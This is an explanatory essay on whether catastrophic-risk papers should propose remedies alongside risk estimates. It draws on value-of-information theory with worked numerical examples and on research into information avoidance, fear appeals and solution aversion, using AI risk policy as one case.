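# Whether a risk paper should propose a remedy, and why unmeasured risks tend to go unacted on

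## The question and the argument behind it

Researchers who study catastrophic risk write about events that could kill millions of people or end humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and accidents with new technology. Their papers usually describe a danger and often quantify it. Some authors also propose a law, a treaty or a line in a budget, while others leave the response to somebody else.

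Many people in the field think a risk paper should not stop at an estimate. They argue that officials ignore estimates that come without a course of action, and that nobody acts on a danger nobody has measured. If they are right, anyone who finds a risk should estimate its size and propose a remedy in the same paper. This advice would apply to floods and toxic chemicals as much as to human extinction, although much of the recent argument over it concerns artificial intelligence.

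### Risk estimates and existential risk

A risk estimate states how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It may be a number, a range, or a place in a ranking such as "high" or "low". Safety engineers routinely pair likelihood with severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety for people who write technical standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Writers also use "risk" for the thing that might do the harm, a usage that *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists. Someone who calls a virus laboratory "a risk" in that sense has named a danger but has not yet estimated its likelihood or severity.

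An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom included both in his 2002 definition. The definition includes the second because analysts of existential risk worry about some outcomes that humanity would survive at least as much as they worry about extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives two examples. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level with no return of advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world.

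Not everyone uses the wide definition. When Congress added a part on these risks to the U.S. Code in December 2022, it defined existential risk as only the potential for human extinction. It put the other disasters under "global catastrophic risk", meaning events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also limits the term to extinction, on the grounds that the AI debate is mostly about extinction. Two estimates of "existential risk" may therefore measure different things, and an estimate for extinction alone can never be higher than a consistent estimate for the wider class.

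Global catastrophic risk is defined even more loosely. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) discusses one definition with a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and notes that cancer kills about 10 million people every year.

### What counts as a remedy

A remedy section in a risk paper sets out what somebody could or should do about the risk. Remedies differ in how much work they leave to the official who reads them.

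A call for research leaves nearly all of the risk in place. In the summary of its assessment, for instance, RAND recommends a larger, federally funded research agenda to reduce uncertainty about global catastrophic and existential risks. That may be sensible, but it does not by itself make a pandemic less likely.

The philosopher Toby Ord ended *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, with an appendix of policy and research recommendations. A commentary, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, notes that the list contains nothing specific to several dangers Ord names, including nanotechnology and dystopian futures. An author can evidently discuss a risk in a book without offering a remedy for it at the end.

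In a ranked recommendation, the author compares the options and puts them in order. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, uses an example from a trial in Amravati, India, in which researchers gave some small-business owners a cash grant of roughly $100. He compares giving the grant to nobody, to everybody, or only to owners over 29 whom their peers rank highly. An official can see from the comparison how the options rank and what they cost. Targeted grants come out about 5 per cent below grants for everybody, a gap too imprecise to treat as a real difference, and they cost a quarter as much.

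A request to a named official or government leaves a choice close to yes or no. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI made several such requests in *Taking control*, an October 2023 paper addressed to the governments about to meet at the UK's AI Safety Summit. For example, he asks the UK to announce a further summit within three months to found an international AI organisation. The most finished remedy is a draft statute or treaty, which a government could in principle adopt as it stands. Miotti has also drafted one of these, for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train an AI system.

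Whether a call for research belongs in this range is debatable. Academic papers very often end with one. If it counts, most of them have a remedy section, and the claim that officials ignore papers without a remedy section becomes very hard to check.

### A paper without a remedy and a paper that is mostly remedy

Ziosi and her twenty-eight co-authors left remedies out on purpose. They examine how organisations should manage the risks of frontier AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. They collect the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sort them by cause: experts disagree on the science, AI practice clashes with established risk management, or everyone agrees on what to do but nobody has done it. The abstract states that the paper "does not propose specific solutions". They later explain that solutions "may be best formulated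 by situated actors", meaning people inside the companies, regulators and standards bodies concerned.

That paper does offer a remedy of sorts. Ziosi and colleagues formulate research questions and name who ought to pursue them, so in the range above their paper is a call for research addressed to particular parties. They also start from no fixed set of risks, because they are interested in how organisations find and assess risks of any kind.

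*Taking control* has the opposite proportions. Miotti proposes that governments set up a single multinational body to do all the most advanced AI research, prohibit anyone else from training a system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and require developers of potentially dangerous systems below that cap to prove them safe before going ahead. He supplies sentences that governments could paste into a joint statement, a matching UK action for each, and a timetable in which most major AI powers sign a treaty within twelve months of the summit. The case that the risk is real takes up a few paragraphs. The only estimate of its likelihood there comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10 to 25 per cent. Miotti gives no figure for how much his three measures would reduce that chance.

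Neither paper does both of the jobs that the advice asks for. The closest count of how often researchers leave out the remedy comes from economics. Opocher took papers published from 2015 to 2025 in five journals of the American Economic Association and had a language model, GPT-5.2, read the full text of each. He found 517 policy recommendations in 321 of the 471 empirical papers (68 per cent) and none in the other 150. His definition covers any claim, stated or implied, about who should receive a treatment, whether to adopt or stop a policy, or how much to spend. A call for more research would not qualify on its own.

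The two-thirds figure needs some care because Opocher describes his paper as a work in progress, and 471 is a low total for five journals over eleven years. More importantly, economists often start with an intervention to study, such as a cash grant or a minimum wage, so they already have a candidate remedy, while someone who estimates the chance of a supervolcanic eruption does not. Two-thirds is therefore a base rate for applied economics, and the rate for risk papers could easily be lower.

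### Three senses of "unmeasured"

An unmeasured risk is one for which the decision-maker has no usable estimate. People say this of three quite different situations.

*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the possible causes of extinction and their likelihoods, gives expert estimates where they are available. For some causes none are available, perhaps only because no one has yet done the work.

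Sometimes estimates exist but differ so much that they would support opposite decisions, as with AI. Amodei's estimate is 10 to 25 per cent, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for 99.999 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks the worry is misplaced. Policymakers hear all of these views in some form. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes policymakers sitting through Yampolskiy's argument at a summit side event.

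Sometimes a risk is not estimable, meaning that no known method would give a figure good enough to guide a decision. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, survey a range of methods for estimating existential hazards, including opinion polls, simplified models and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that current estimates of AI existential risk are not good enough to guide decisions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a milder view. He accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, since there is little empirical evidence of AI catastrophe, but he recommends ways of expressing uncertainty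 without probabilities.

People can disagree about which of these headings a risk falls under. Anyone who offers a figure for AI catastrophe presumably thinks the risk can be estimated, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a range of guesses is not a measurement.

Congress seems to have anticipated all three problems. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to send Congress expert estimates of total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. For individual threats, it requires separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, with their uncertainties, only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The Secretary must also list every potential threat, including the very unlikely ones, and explain what limits the government's ability to assess them. RAND researchers carried out an assessment under this law and included a section headed "Why We Do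 Not Focus on Probabilities".

### The argument, step by step

The case for measuring a risk and proposing a remedy in the same paper needs two more terms. Uptake is the series of steps by which someone with the power to act notices a finding, believes it, adopts it and carries it out. Analysis is the work of finding, estimating and explaining risks and of devising responses to them. The argument then runs:

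1. Officials attend to what they can act on.
2. They pass over a risk estimate that brings no action with it.
3. A risk without an estimate loses out to risks that have one.
4. Uptake, more than analysis, now limits how far anyone reduces risk.
5. So a risk paper should measure the risk and propose a remedy.

Premise 1 has a long history in political science. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) begins with the observation that governments face more problems than they have attention for, so only some reach the agenda. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises the best-known account of what happens next, by the political scientist John Kingdon. Attention can shift to a new problem very suddenly, but policy may change dramatically only once policymakers are both willing and able to solve it. RAND reproduces a similar chain for people in general,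 in which someone can rate a risk as high and still do nothing because they lack the motivation, trust or means to act.

Premise 2 is a stronger claim than premise 1, though the two are easy to confuse. An official who cares only about problems with solutions might still respond to a risk estimate that comes without a remedy by asking her staff to find one. According to premise 2, this usually doesn't happen. Premise 3 is about competition between risks. It resembles what psychologists call quantification fixation, the tendency to favour the option that is better on whichever attribute is given as a number. Premise 4 is a claim about the present, and whether it is true could vary between fields and change within ten years. CeSIA's head states it outright for AI. He also declares an interest, because his organisation does the kind of advocacy he wants more of.

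The first two premises support the part of the conclusion about remedies, and the third supports the part about measurement. The fourth gives a reason for an author to devote pages to getting a finding adopted instead of to more analysis.

Statement 5 is a recommendation, and it could be wrong even if premises 1 to 4 are all true. Those premises imply that officials need an estimate and a course of action, but not that the same authors must supply both in the same paper. One section of the U.S. Code requires the report on risk, and another requires a strategy for supplying food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophe. People who are good at estimating a risk may be poor judges of what would reduce it, which is close to the reason Ziosi and colleagues give for holding back. Such people may also propose something so unwelcome that readers start to doubt the estimate.

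Premise 4 can even support an argument for work other than writing papers. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* accepts the premise and concludes that the field should spend more of its effort on repeated conversations with policymakers, warning that "most likely, no one will read your 50-page paper". The advice to measure risks has a separate problem, since nobody can follow it when no known method can estimate the risk.

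Some people also reach a conclusion like 5 without these premises. Adam Finkel's solution-focused risk assessment, for example, starts by comparing possible remedies instead of first estimating the size of the problem.

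## What a risk estimate is worth when no remedy is known

An official who ignores a risk estimate because it comes without a remedy may not be making a mistake. Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a person's choices. If the official has only one option, even a perfectly accurate estimate can't improve her choice, and premise 2 of the argument (that officials pass over such estimates) would describe sensible behaviour. This reasoning assumes, however, that she can't look for a remedy.

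### The value of information

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of this value back at least to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) describe a decision-maker who has a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world, and a probability for each state. If she chooses now, she takes the action with the best average result across the states. If she will learn the state before choosing, she can take the best action for whichever state it is, so she expects the average of those best results. The value of perfect information is the difference between the two averages.

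Write *L(a, s)* for the loss from action *a* in state *s*, and E for the average over states. Then

$$V = \min_a \mathrm{E}[L(a,s)] - \mathrm{E}[\min_a L(a,s)]$$

The first term is the expected loss from choosing now, and the second is the expected loss from choosing after learning. (Raiffa and Schlaifer write this equivalently in terms of gains, with maximums.) *V* can't be negative, because someone who learns a fact can still do what she would have done without it. It is zero when one action is best in every state. Raiffa and Schlaifer draw a case with three actions where the decision-maker initially prefers the second. News that moves her to the first action is worth the difference in value between the two, and news that leaves her with the second is worth nothing.

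The losses needn't be in money. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example, the director of a clinic might compare an old drug and a new one by the number of patients cured.

*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, defines value of information differently, as the expected fall in uncertainty about a question, measured in bits. That definition suits a forecaster who only wants to know the answer, but an official could become much less uncertain and still have no better option.

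The engineer Ronald Howard objected to measures of information based only on probability in his 1966 article "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He pointed out that such a measure assigns the same amount of information to losing all your shares and eating whale steak for supper if the two are equally probable.

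Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 1/96 to that, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, so uncertainty alone can't explain the gap. Howard explains that a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether to win, by bidding just under it or staying out, while knowing its own cost gives it much less control.

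He also uses the clairvoyant's price, which is what perfect knowledge would be worth, as a limit on what anyone should pay a real expert. In his example, the company shouldn't hire cost accountants unless they charge well under 1/96.

### A risk with and without a remedy

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units. An official thinks its probability is either 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent and considers the two equally likely. Her expected loss is 50.5 units.

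Now suppose scientists find out which figure is right. If it is 10 per cent, she expects to lose 100, and if it is 0.1 per cent, she expects to lose 1. Before they tell her, her expected loss is still the average of the two, 50.5. With no remedy, she can't act differently in either case, so the estimate is worth 0.

Next, give her a remedy that costs 20 and halves the risk. Her expected costs are now:

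| | Risk is 10% | Risk is 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Use the remedy | 70 | 20.5 | 45.25 |
| Choose after a perfect estimate | 70 | 1 | 35.5 |

Without the estimate, she should use the remedy, at an average cost of 45.25. With the estimate, she uses the remedy only if the risk is 10 per cent, and her average cost falls to 35.5. The estimate is therefore worth 9.75.

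All of that gain comes from the low-risk case, where the estimate keeps her from spending 20 to remove an expected loss of 0.5. Here she can use the measurement to see when not to act, although people usually want risks measured so that officials will act. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the remedy had cost 30, she would have done nothing without an estimate, and the whole gain of 10 would have come from acting in the high-risk case.

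For an official who starts with neither the estimate nor the remedy, learning the estimate alone is worth 0. Learning the remedy alone is worth 5.25, because it lowers her expected cost from 50.5 to 45.25. Learning both is worth 15, much more than the two separate values added together. Howard found the same pattern in his auction, where knowing both the cost and the rival bid was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

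This is probably the best support in decision theory for people who want both an estimate and a remedy, though the official gains the same 15 if a geologist sends her the estimate and an engineer sends her the remedy.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied this kind of calculation to global catastrophic risk, using impacts from two types of near-Earth object as an example. He measured the benefit as cost-effectiveness in reducing risk, to avoid setting a price on a life. His framework covers research into how large a risk is and how well the possible remedies work.

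Testing a remedy can be worth as much as measuring the risk. Suppose the official's remedy is equally likely to remove the risk or do nothing, so that on average it still halves the risk. If she learns whether it works, but nothing more about the size of the risk, she expects to pay 20 when it works and 50.5 when it doesn't, or 35.25 on average. That knowledge is worth 10, a little more than the 9.75 she would gain from a perfect estimate of the risk. A researcher with time for only one study would therefore do slightly better to test the remedy.

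Real studies are imperfect, but Barrett thinks that even imperfect information could be valuable for decisions about catastrophic risk, and in this example it sometimes is. A study that picks the right figure four times in five is worth 4.8. One that is right three times in five is worth nothing, because the official would use the remedy whatever it found. Even if it indicated the lower figure, she should still put the risk at 4.06 per cent, just above the 4 per cent at which the remedy is worth its cost (the break-even probability).

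### When somebody has to look for the remedy

When a risk paper contains no remedy, often nobody has looked very hard for one. So far we have made the large assumption that if the official has no remedy, she can do nothing to find one.

In their preface, Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the first step of any analysis as "a purely intuitive selection" of the courses of action that seem worth considering, and say that formal methods apply only after that. They also accept that informal thinking will often cut the list to a single contender, leaving nothing to analyze formally. The official with no remedy is in this position, because the only action on her list is "do nothing".

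A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Value of Information* makes a similar complaint about using the method to choose a career. The commenter, a graduate student in operations research, calls that choice "more of a search problem", because working out the options is probably harder than picking one. The same seems true of many catastrophic risks, especially new ones.

Suppose, then, that the official looks for a remedy. A search costs 5 and has a 50 per cent chance of finding the earlier remedy, which costs 20 and halves the risk. If the search fails, she has spent the 5 and still faces the original risk.

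Without an estimate, the search isn't worth making. She pays 5 to search, then faces an expected cost of 45.25 if she finds the remedy and 50.5 if she doesn't. Including the 5, her total cost averages 52.875, more than the 50.5 she expects if she does nothing.

With a perfect estimate, she can search only when the risk is high. If it is 10 per cent, she pays 5 to search and then faces a cost of 70 or 100, for an average total of 90, compared with an expected loss of 100 if she does nothing. If it is 0.1 per cent, her expected loss is 1, so she has no reason to look for a remedy that costs 20. Her average over the two cases is 45.5, so the estimate is worth 5.

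The estimate was worth 0 when she had no remedy and couldn't search for one. Now that she can search, she can use the estimate to decide whether to do so, even though she still has no remedy when she reads it. An estimate without a known remedy can therefore be worth having, even if we value estimates only for changing decisions.

The value of the estimate depends on the search's cost and chance of success. If the chance of success stays at 50 per cent, an official without an estimate would pay at most about 2.6 for a search, and one who knows that the risk is 10 per cent would pay up to 15. If the search costs an amount between those figures, only the official with the estimate would pay for it. Above 15, neither should search, so the estimate is worthless again. The same is true if a search that costs 5 has less than a one-in-six chance of success. An estimate of the chance that a gamma-ray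 burst will hit the Earth may well be worthless for this reason, because it is hard to imagine what a search for a remedy would find.

The official could instead search for a remedy first and pay for an estimate only if she finds one, which is closer to what Adam Finkel recommends. In this example, either step has an even chance of making the other unnecessary, because she needn't search if the risk turns out to be low and has no use for an estimate if the search fails. She should therefore start with whichever step is cheaper. If the estimate costs 3 and the search 5, her total expected cost is 48.5 when she estimates first and 49.5 when she searches first.

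That rule is too simple for real cases, where the odds are rarely even and you can learn something about the risk even from a half-finished search. But it does suggest that the right order varies from risk to risk. Estimating how often large asteroids hit the Earth presumably costs less than developing a way to deflect one. For AI the reverse could easily be true, since experts still disagree by several orders of magnitude about the probability of a catastrophe, while anyone can list candidate remedies in an afternoon.

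This reasoning shows that officials should sometimes start searching for a remedy when they read an alarming estimate, not that they do. Premise 2 could still accurately describe what they do, in which case they would be losing something by it.

### Other uses for a bare estimate

Even before anyone looks for a remedy, the official can usually do something. Governments can take general precautions, such as food stocks and emergency communications, that help a little against many disasters. Suppose a stockpile costs 3 and would reduce the damage from this disaster by 5 per cent. Without an estimate of the risk, it isn't worth buying, because it would raise her expected cost from 50.5 to 50.975. If she knows that the risk is 10 per cent, it is worth buying, because it cuts her expected cost from 100 to 98. The estimate is then worth 1 on average. This is a small amount, but the calculation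 ignores the stockpile's value in other disasters.

An estimate can also affect what she does about other risks. The American Economic Association, summarising *Averting Catastrophes* by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, explains that each possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. Governments should therefore consider all of them together, though cost-benefit analysts typically consider them one at a time. For example, a high enough chance of human extinction this century would make a dam built to last two hundred years a worse investment, even if nobody could reduce that chance.

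Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, propose a single study of all global catastrophic risks so that people can compare the risks and the opportunities to reduce them. A risk estimate would be useful in such a study even if no remedy were known. If a government can pay for only one search for a remedy, it needs some idea of which risk to spend the money on.

A risk estimate can inform decisions other than how to reduce the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses estimates of extinction risk to ask whether speeding up science is good. Faster science could mean an extra year in a dangerous period, so a programme that advances science by a year has to make up for that by permanently lowering the risk. The paper uses an annual extinction risk of 0.00016 per cent from superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting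 contests) and one of 0.00385 per cent from experts in the relevant fields. It finds that the programme would need to cut the annual risk by about 2 per cent to lower the overall chance of extinction.

The experts' figure is about 24 times the superforecasters', but both are so small that they barely affect the formula's result, so the 2 per cent threshold is almost the same whichever is right. Settling the disagreement would therefore be worth almost nothing on this particular test, since an estimate can bear on a decision without changing it.

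Perhaps most importantly, the estimate may have readers besides the official. The same estimate is worth 0 to someone with no remedy and no way to find one, 5 to someone who can pay for a search, and 9.75 to someone who already has a remedy ready to use. An author who writes for a minister can't know which engineers, insurers or charities will also read the paper. If one of them has a remedy the author has never heard of, that reader may get the most value from the estimate. This can only happen if the paper reaches such people, and a confidential briefing to one ministry probably won't.

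### What the calculation leaves out

In the worked example the official reads the estimate for free. Real officials have far more to read than they have time for. Suppose that reading and checking a paper takes time worth 8 to an official who starts with no remedy. A bare estimate that might prompt a search is worth 5 to her, so she should leave it unread. A paper with the same estimate and a remedy is worth 15, so she should read it. An official who is short of time could follow premise 2 quite rationally, provided she can tell from the summary which kind of paper she has. (On the other hand, a single number takes less time to read than a number and a draft treaty.)

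She also has to trust the authors. In the search example, a perfect estimate is worth 5. If she thinks the authors report the right figure only three times in five, the value falls to 0.05, because the search is only just worth making even when they report the high figure. If she suspects them of campaigning and thinks they would report the high figure whatever they found, the value falls to zero, however careful the analysis.

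Incentives also matter, because the official may not bear the losses herself. When the risk is 10 per cent, the remedy costs 20 and saves the public an expected 50. But if the 20 comes out of her agency's budget, and she gives the public's losses less than 40 per cent of the weight she gives her own costs, she still won't use it. So even a perfect estimate wouldn't change what she does, although the public would gain if it did. She may also prefer not to know about a danger she would be held responsible for. That preference makes no sense in Raiffa and Schlaifer's framework, where free information never makes a decision worse.

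Knowing more can also do harm in some settings. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee against this breaks down when a person's actions change the probabilities of the states she is trying to learn about, which often happens when other people respond to what she does. A flood doesn't react to a flood estimate, but a saboteur can use a published ranking of weak dams to choose his target. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* examines a related effect, in which acquiring information publicly can change the decision-maker's own prior judgements and therefore the information's value to her.

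Raiffa and Schlaifer's decision-maker has also listed every state of the world she thinks possible. A reader who has never thought of a disaster benefits from a warning even before she reaches any number, because she learns that the disaster could happen. Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, measures this benefit separately and proves that it and the value of information add up to a constant, so a person who would gain more from awareness would gain less from information. But Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that someone who is unaware of some events can misread what she learns and end up worse off, even if her probabilities for everything she is aware of are correct.

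Finally, a paper can affect a reader without changing her probabilities. *Towards a Behavioral Theory of Communication* separates the information in a message from instruction, which concerns how well the available actions work, and from motivation, which concerns how much the reader values her objectives. A remedy section mostly instructs. An estimate of a million deaths might motivate an official to care more about a danger she already knew of. The calculation above leaves out this effect because it holds her preferences fixed.

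## How people and officials respond to a warning without a course of action

In decision theory, an estimate that nobody can use normally has zero value, not negative value. But some people pay not to find out whether they have a disease, which suggests that they give the information negative value. That goes further than premise 2, which is only that officials pass over an estimate without a remedy.

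Most experiments on this subject involve students, patients or survey volunteers, and the danger is usually to their own health. Officials could easily react differently, because they read about dangers to other people, have staff to help them, and may have to defend their choices in public.

### People who would rather not know

In a study reported by Jefferson Public Radio (2014), researchers offered students blood tests for two types of herpes and charged $10 to anyone who declined a test, so that people wouldn't refuse merely from lack of interest. Five per cent still refused the test for the milder type, and three times as many refused the test for the more severe one. The most common reason they gave was that the result might cause needless stress or anxiety. Neither type has a cure, so the gap between the refusal rates probably reflects the severity of the disease and doesn't show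 whether a remedy would have changed anyone's mind.

According to HealthDay's *People Shun Help for Illnesses They View as 'Untreatable'* (2006), Erica Dawson, Kenneth Savitsky and David Dunning told participants that they were at risk of alopecia areata, a condition that can cause hair loss. They told one group that it was severe and untreatable, and the other that it was treatable. People in the untreatable group were less likely to ask for a conclusive genetic test or to volunteer for a future study of the disease. They also avoided looking at a brochure about it in private.

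The brochure result counts against publishing a risk estimate without a remedy, because people who won't open a brochure are unlikely to look for a remedy. But Dawson and her colleagues told this group that no treatment existed. A risk paper without a remedy section usually doesn't address whether a remedy exists, and its readers may assume that one does.

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets, with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. It counted people who refused a test, stayed away from doctors, did not return for a result, or said they would probably avoid the information.

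| Disease | Share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

The order fits the idea that people avoid news they can't use, with a manageable disease at the top and two incurable ones at the bottom. However, the Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies, and its interval is too wide for the figure to be of much use. The intervals for diabetes and Huntington's disease also overlap. The diseases differ in many ways besides treatability, such as stigma. Offer and colleagues expect people's beliefs about treatability to matter, but they didn't test this.

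Taken at face value, the table shows that about 60 per cent of people did not avoid information about the two incurable diseases. If officials behaved like these participants, they would read most estimates that come without a course of action. The true share of people who don't avoid such information could be lower, because some of the studies asked only what people would do. Neuroscience News' *Want to Know Your Alzheimer's Risk?* describes a Washington University study in which far more healthy volunteers said they wanted to know their risk of Alzheimer's dementia than learned it when given the chance.

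Offer and colleagues also found that people who felt able to manage their own health avoided information less (a correlation of −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1). Fatalists avoided it more (0.20), as did people who felt overloaded with information (0.26) and those with less trust in the medical system. Avoidance had zero correlation with how threatened people felt. These results are consistent with the idea that people avoid information because they feel helpless, and that the size of the danger matters less.

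A more direct test of that idea found little support for it. *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance* reports an experiment and a survey on prediabetes, a condition that people can often reverse. The researchers expected participants who thought their health was unchangeable to avoid learning their risk. In both studies, these participants were mostly no more likely to avoid it than the others.

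### Why useless information can be welcome or unwelcome

Economists can account for people who refuse a free test by letting beliefs matter in themselves. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, assume that what people believe can please or pain them, and that it does so more when they are paying attention to it. A person's desire for the answer to a question is then

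$$D = \sum_{A} p(A)\,U(\pi^{A}, w^{A} \mid S) - U(\pi^{0}, w^{0} \mid S)$$

Here *A* is a possible answer and *p(A)* is its probability. The person's beliefs are *π*, the attention she gives to each question is *w*, and the actions open to her are *S*. The sum is how well off she expects to be after hearing the answer, and the last term is how well off she is now. If she cared only about the results of her actions, *D* would be the ordinary value of information. If she can do nothing about a disease, that part of *D* is zero, leaving only the satisfaction of settling the question and the pain of thinking about bad news. If the pain is greater, she will pay to stay ignorant.

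But *D* can also be positive when there is nothing to do. In five online experiments with 2,361 people, Golman and colleagues offered the answer to a riddle or a score on a test, neither of which could help with any decision. People wanted the answer more when the question felt more important or was fresher in their minds, and they wanted their score more when they expected good news.

One objection to premise 1, that officials attend to what they can act on, is that people also attend to many things they can't act on, such as celebrity gossip. Few questions sound more important than whether humanity will survive the century, so an official might read an estimate of extinction risk with no proposed remedy out of curiosity, though reading it might not lead her to act.

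### Adding "this works" to a frightening message

Public health campaigns often try to scare people with messages that psychologists call fear appeals. A fear appeal describes a danger and warns that it will happen to anyone who doesn't follow the advice given. Many fear appeals also contain efficacy information, which comes in two kinds. Response efficacy is the claim that the advice works, for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus. Self-efficacy is the claim that the reader is able to follow the advice.

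The best-known theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. As *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes it, people who see a serious threat and an effective response try to control the danger, perhaps by planning to get vaccinated. Those who see a serious threat but no effective response try to control their fear by avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing the threat down. *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs* applies the same distinction to medical information, with seeking as a way to control danger and avoidance as a way to control fear.

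If the theory held for officials, an alarming paper without a remedy could make them less willing to believe in the danger than they were before reading it.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of 127 articles with 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a weaker message or none. Fear appeals with efficacy statements had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and those without them had an average effect of 0.21. The average person who saw a fear appeal with an efficacy statement ended up closer to the message's position than about 67 per cent of the comparison group, compared with about 58 per cent when the statement was missing.

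Fear appeals with efficacy statements had roughly double the effect of those without, but those without still worked on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that the milder form of the theory is right and that the prediction of a backfire is wrong. Some individual studies found a backfire, though. In one, a fear appeal had an effect of −0.60 with a low-efficacy message and 1.40 with a high-efficacy one, but each group had only 22 people, and results from groups that small vary a lot by chance.

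A comparison of moderate and high levels of fear found no real difference (−0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). A more frightening description therefore probably does little to make up for a missing remedy.

A meta-analysis by Witte and Allen (2000) found that fear appeals worked better when they told people that the advice was effective or that they were capable of following it, and that both kinds of information helped by about the same amount. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two more carefully. It used 158 comparisons and counted only what people did or intended to do. Fear appeals that said the advice worked had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't mention whether it worked. Telling people they were capable of following the advice made no difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without).

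A gap like this between different studies could have other causes, such as better-written messages, so Bigsby and Albarracín separately analyzed 15 papers that varied efficacy information within a single experiment. Messages with efficacy information did better by 0.79, a large effect. This may be partly because some of the weaker messages actively told people that the advice was difficult or didn't work. The effect was similar whether the better messages contained both kinds of information (0.81) or only response efficacy (0.73).

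The practical lesson for someone writing a risk paper would be to give more of the remedy section to evidence that the remedy works than to assurances that the government can carry it out. However, only one of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used had varied self-efficacy independently, so the evidence for giving less space to assurances is weak. Offer and colleagues found that people who already feel capable do avoid medical information less, but it may be hard to make people feel capable with a sentence in a leaflet.

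A bigger difficulty is that fear appeals contain a remedy by definition. The messages without efficacy information still included advice to stop smoking or check for lumps, and left out only the claim that following it would help. They are like a risk paper with a poorly supported remedy section. A paper with no remedy section has no counterpart in this research, and couldn't easily have one, because the researchers measured success by whether people followed the advice.

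Most of the messages concerned health, and about half of the samples were people aged 18 to 22. Messages about the environment or society are closer to the subject of a risk paper, and in Bigsby and Albarracín's data they had hardly any effect (0.06). Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitude, found a larger effect (0.24), though with a wide interval (0.02 to 0.45). Perhaps people come to care about a shared danger but do little about it because one person's action makes so little difference.

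Evidence about behaviour is also limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured what people did. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw the same information without the frightening part.

### When readers dislike the remedy

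A remedy can also make people less willing to believe in the problem. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this solution aversion in a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. In one of their experiments, Americans read a forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a policy to address it. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and 55 per cent did when it relied on the free market and new green technology. Democrats accepted the forecast about equally often in both cases.

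Campbell and Kay found a similar pattern on the other side of American politics. When they presented looser gun laws as the remedy for violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control tended to play down how common they were.

The science in the climate experiment was the same for everyone, so the remedy must have affected how Republicans judged it. This is a problem for the advice to put an estimate and a remedy in the same paper. If one party finds the remedy repellent, its members could find the estimate much less credible, even though a reader can logically accept a forecast and reject a tax.

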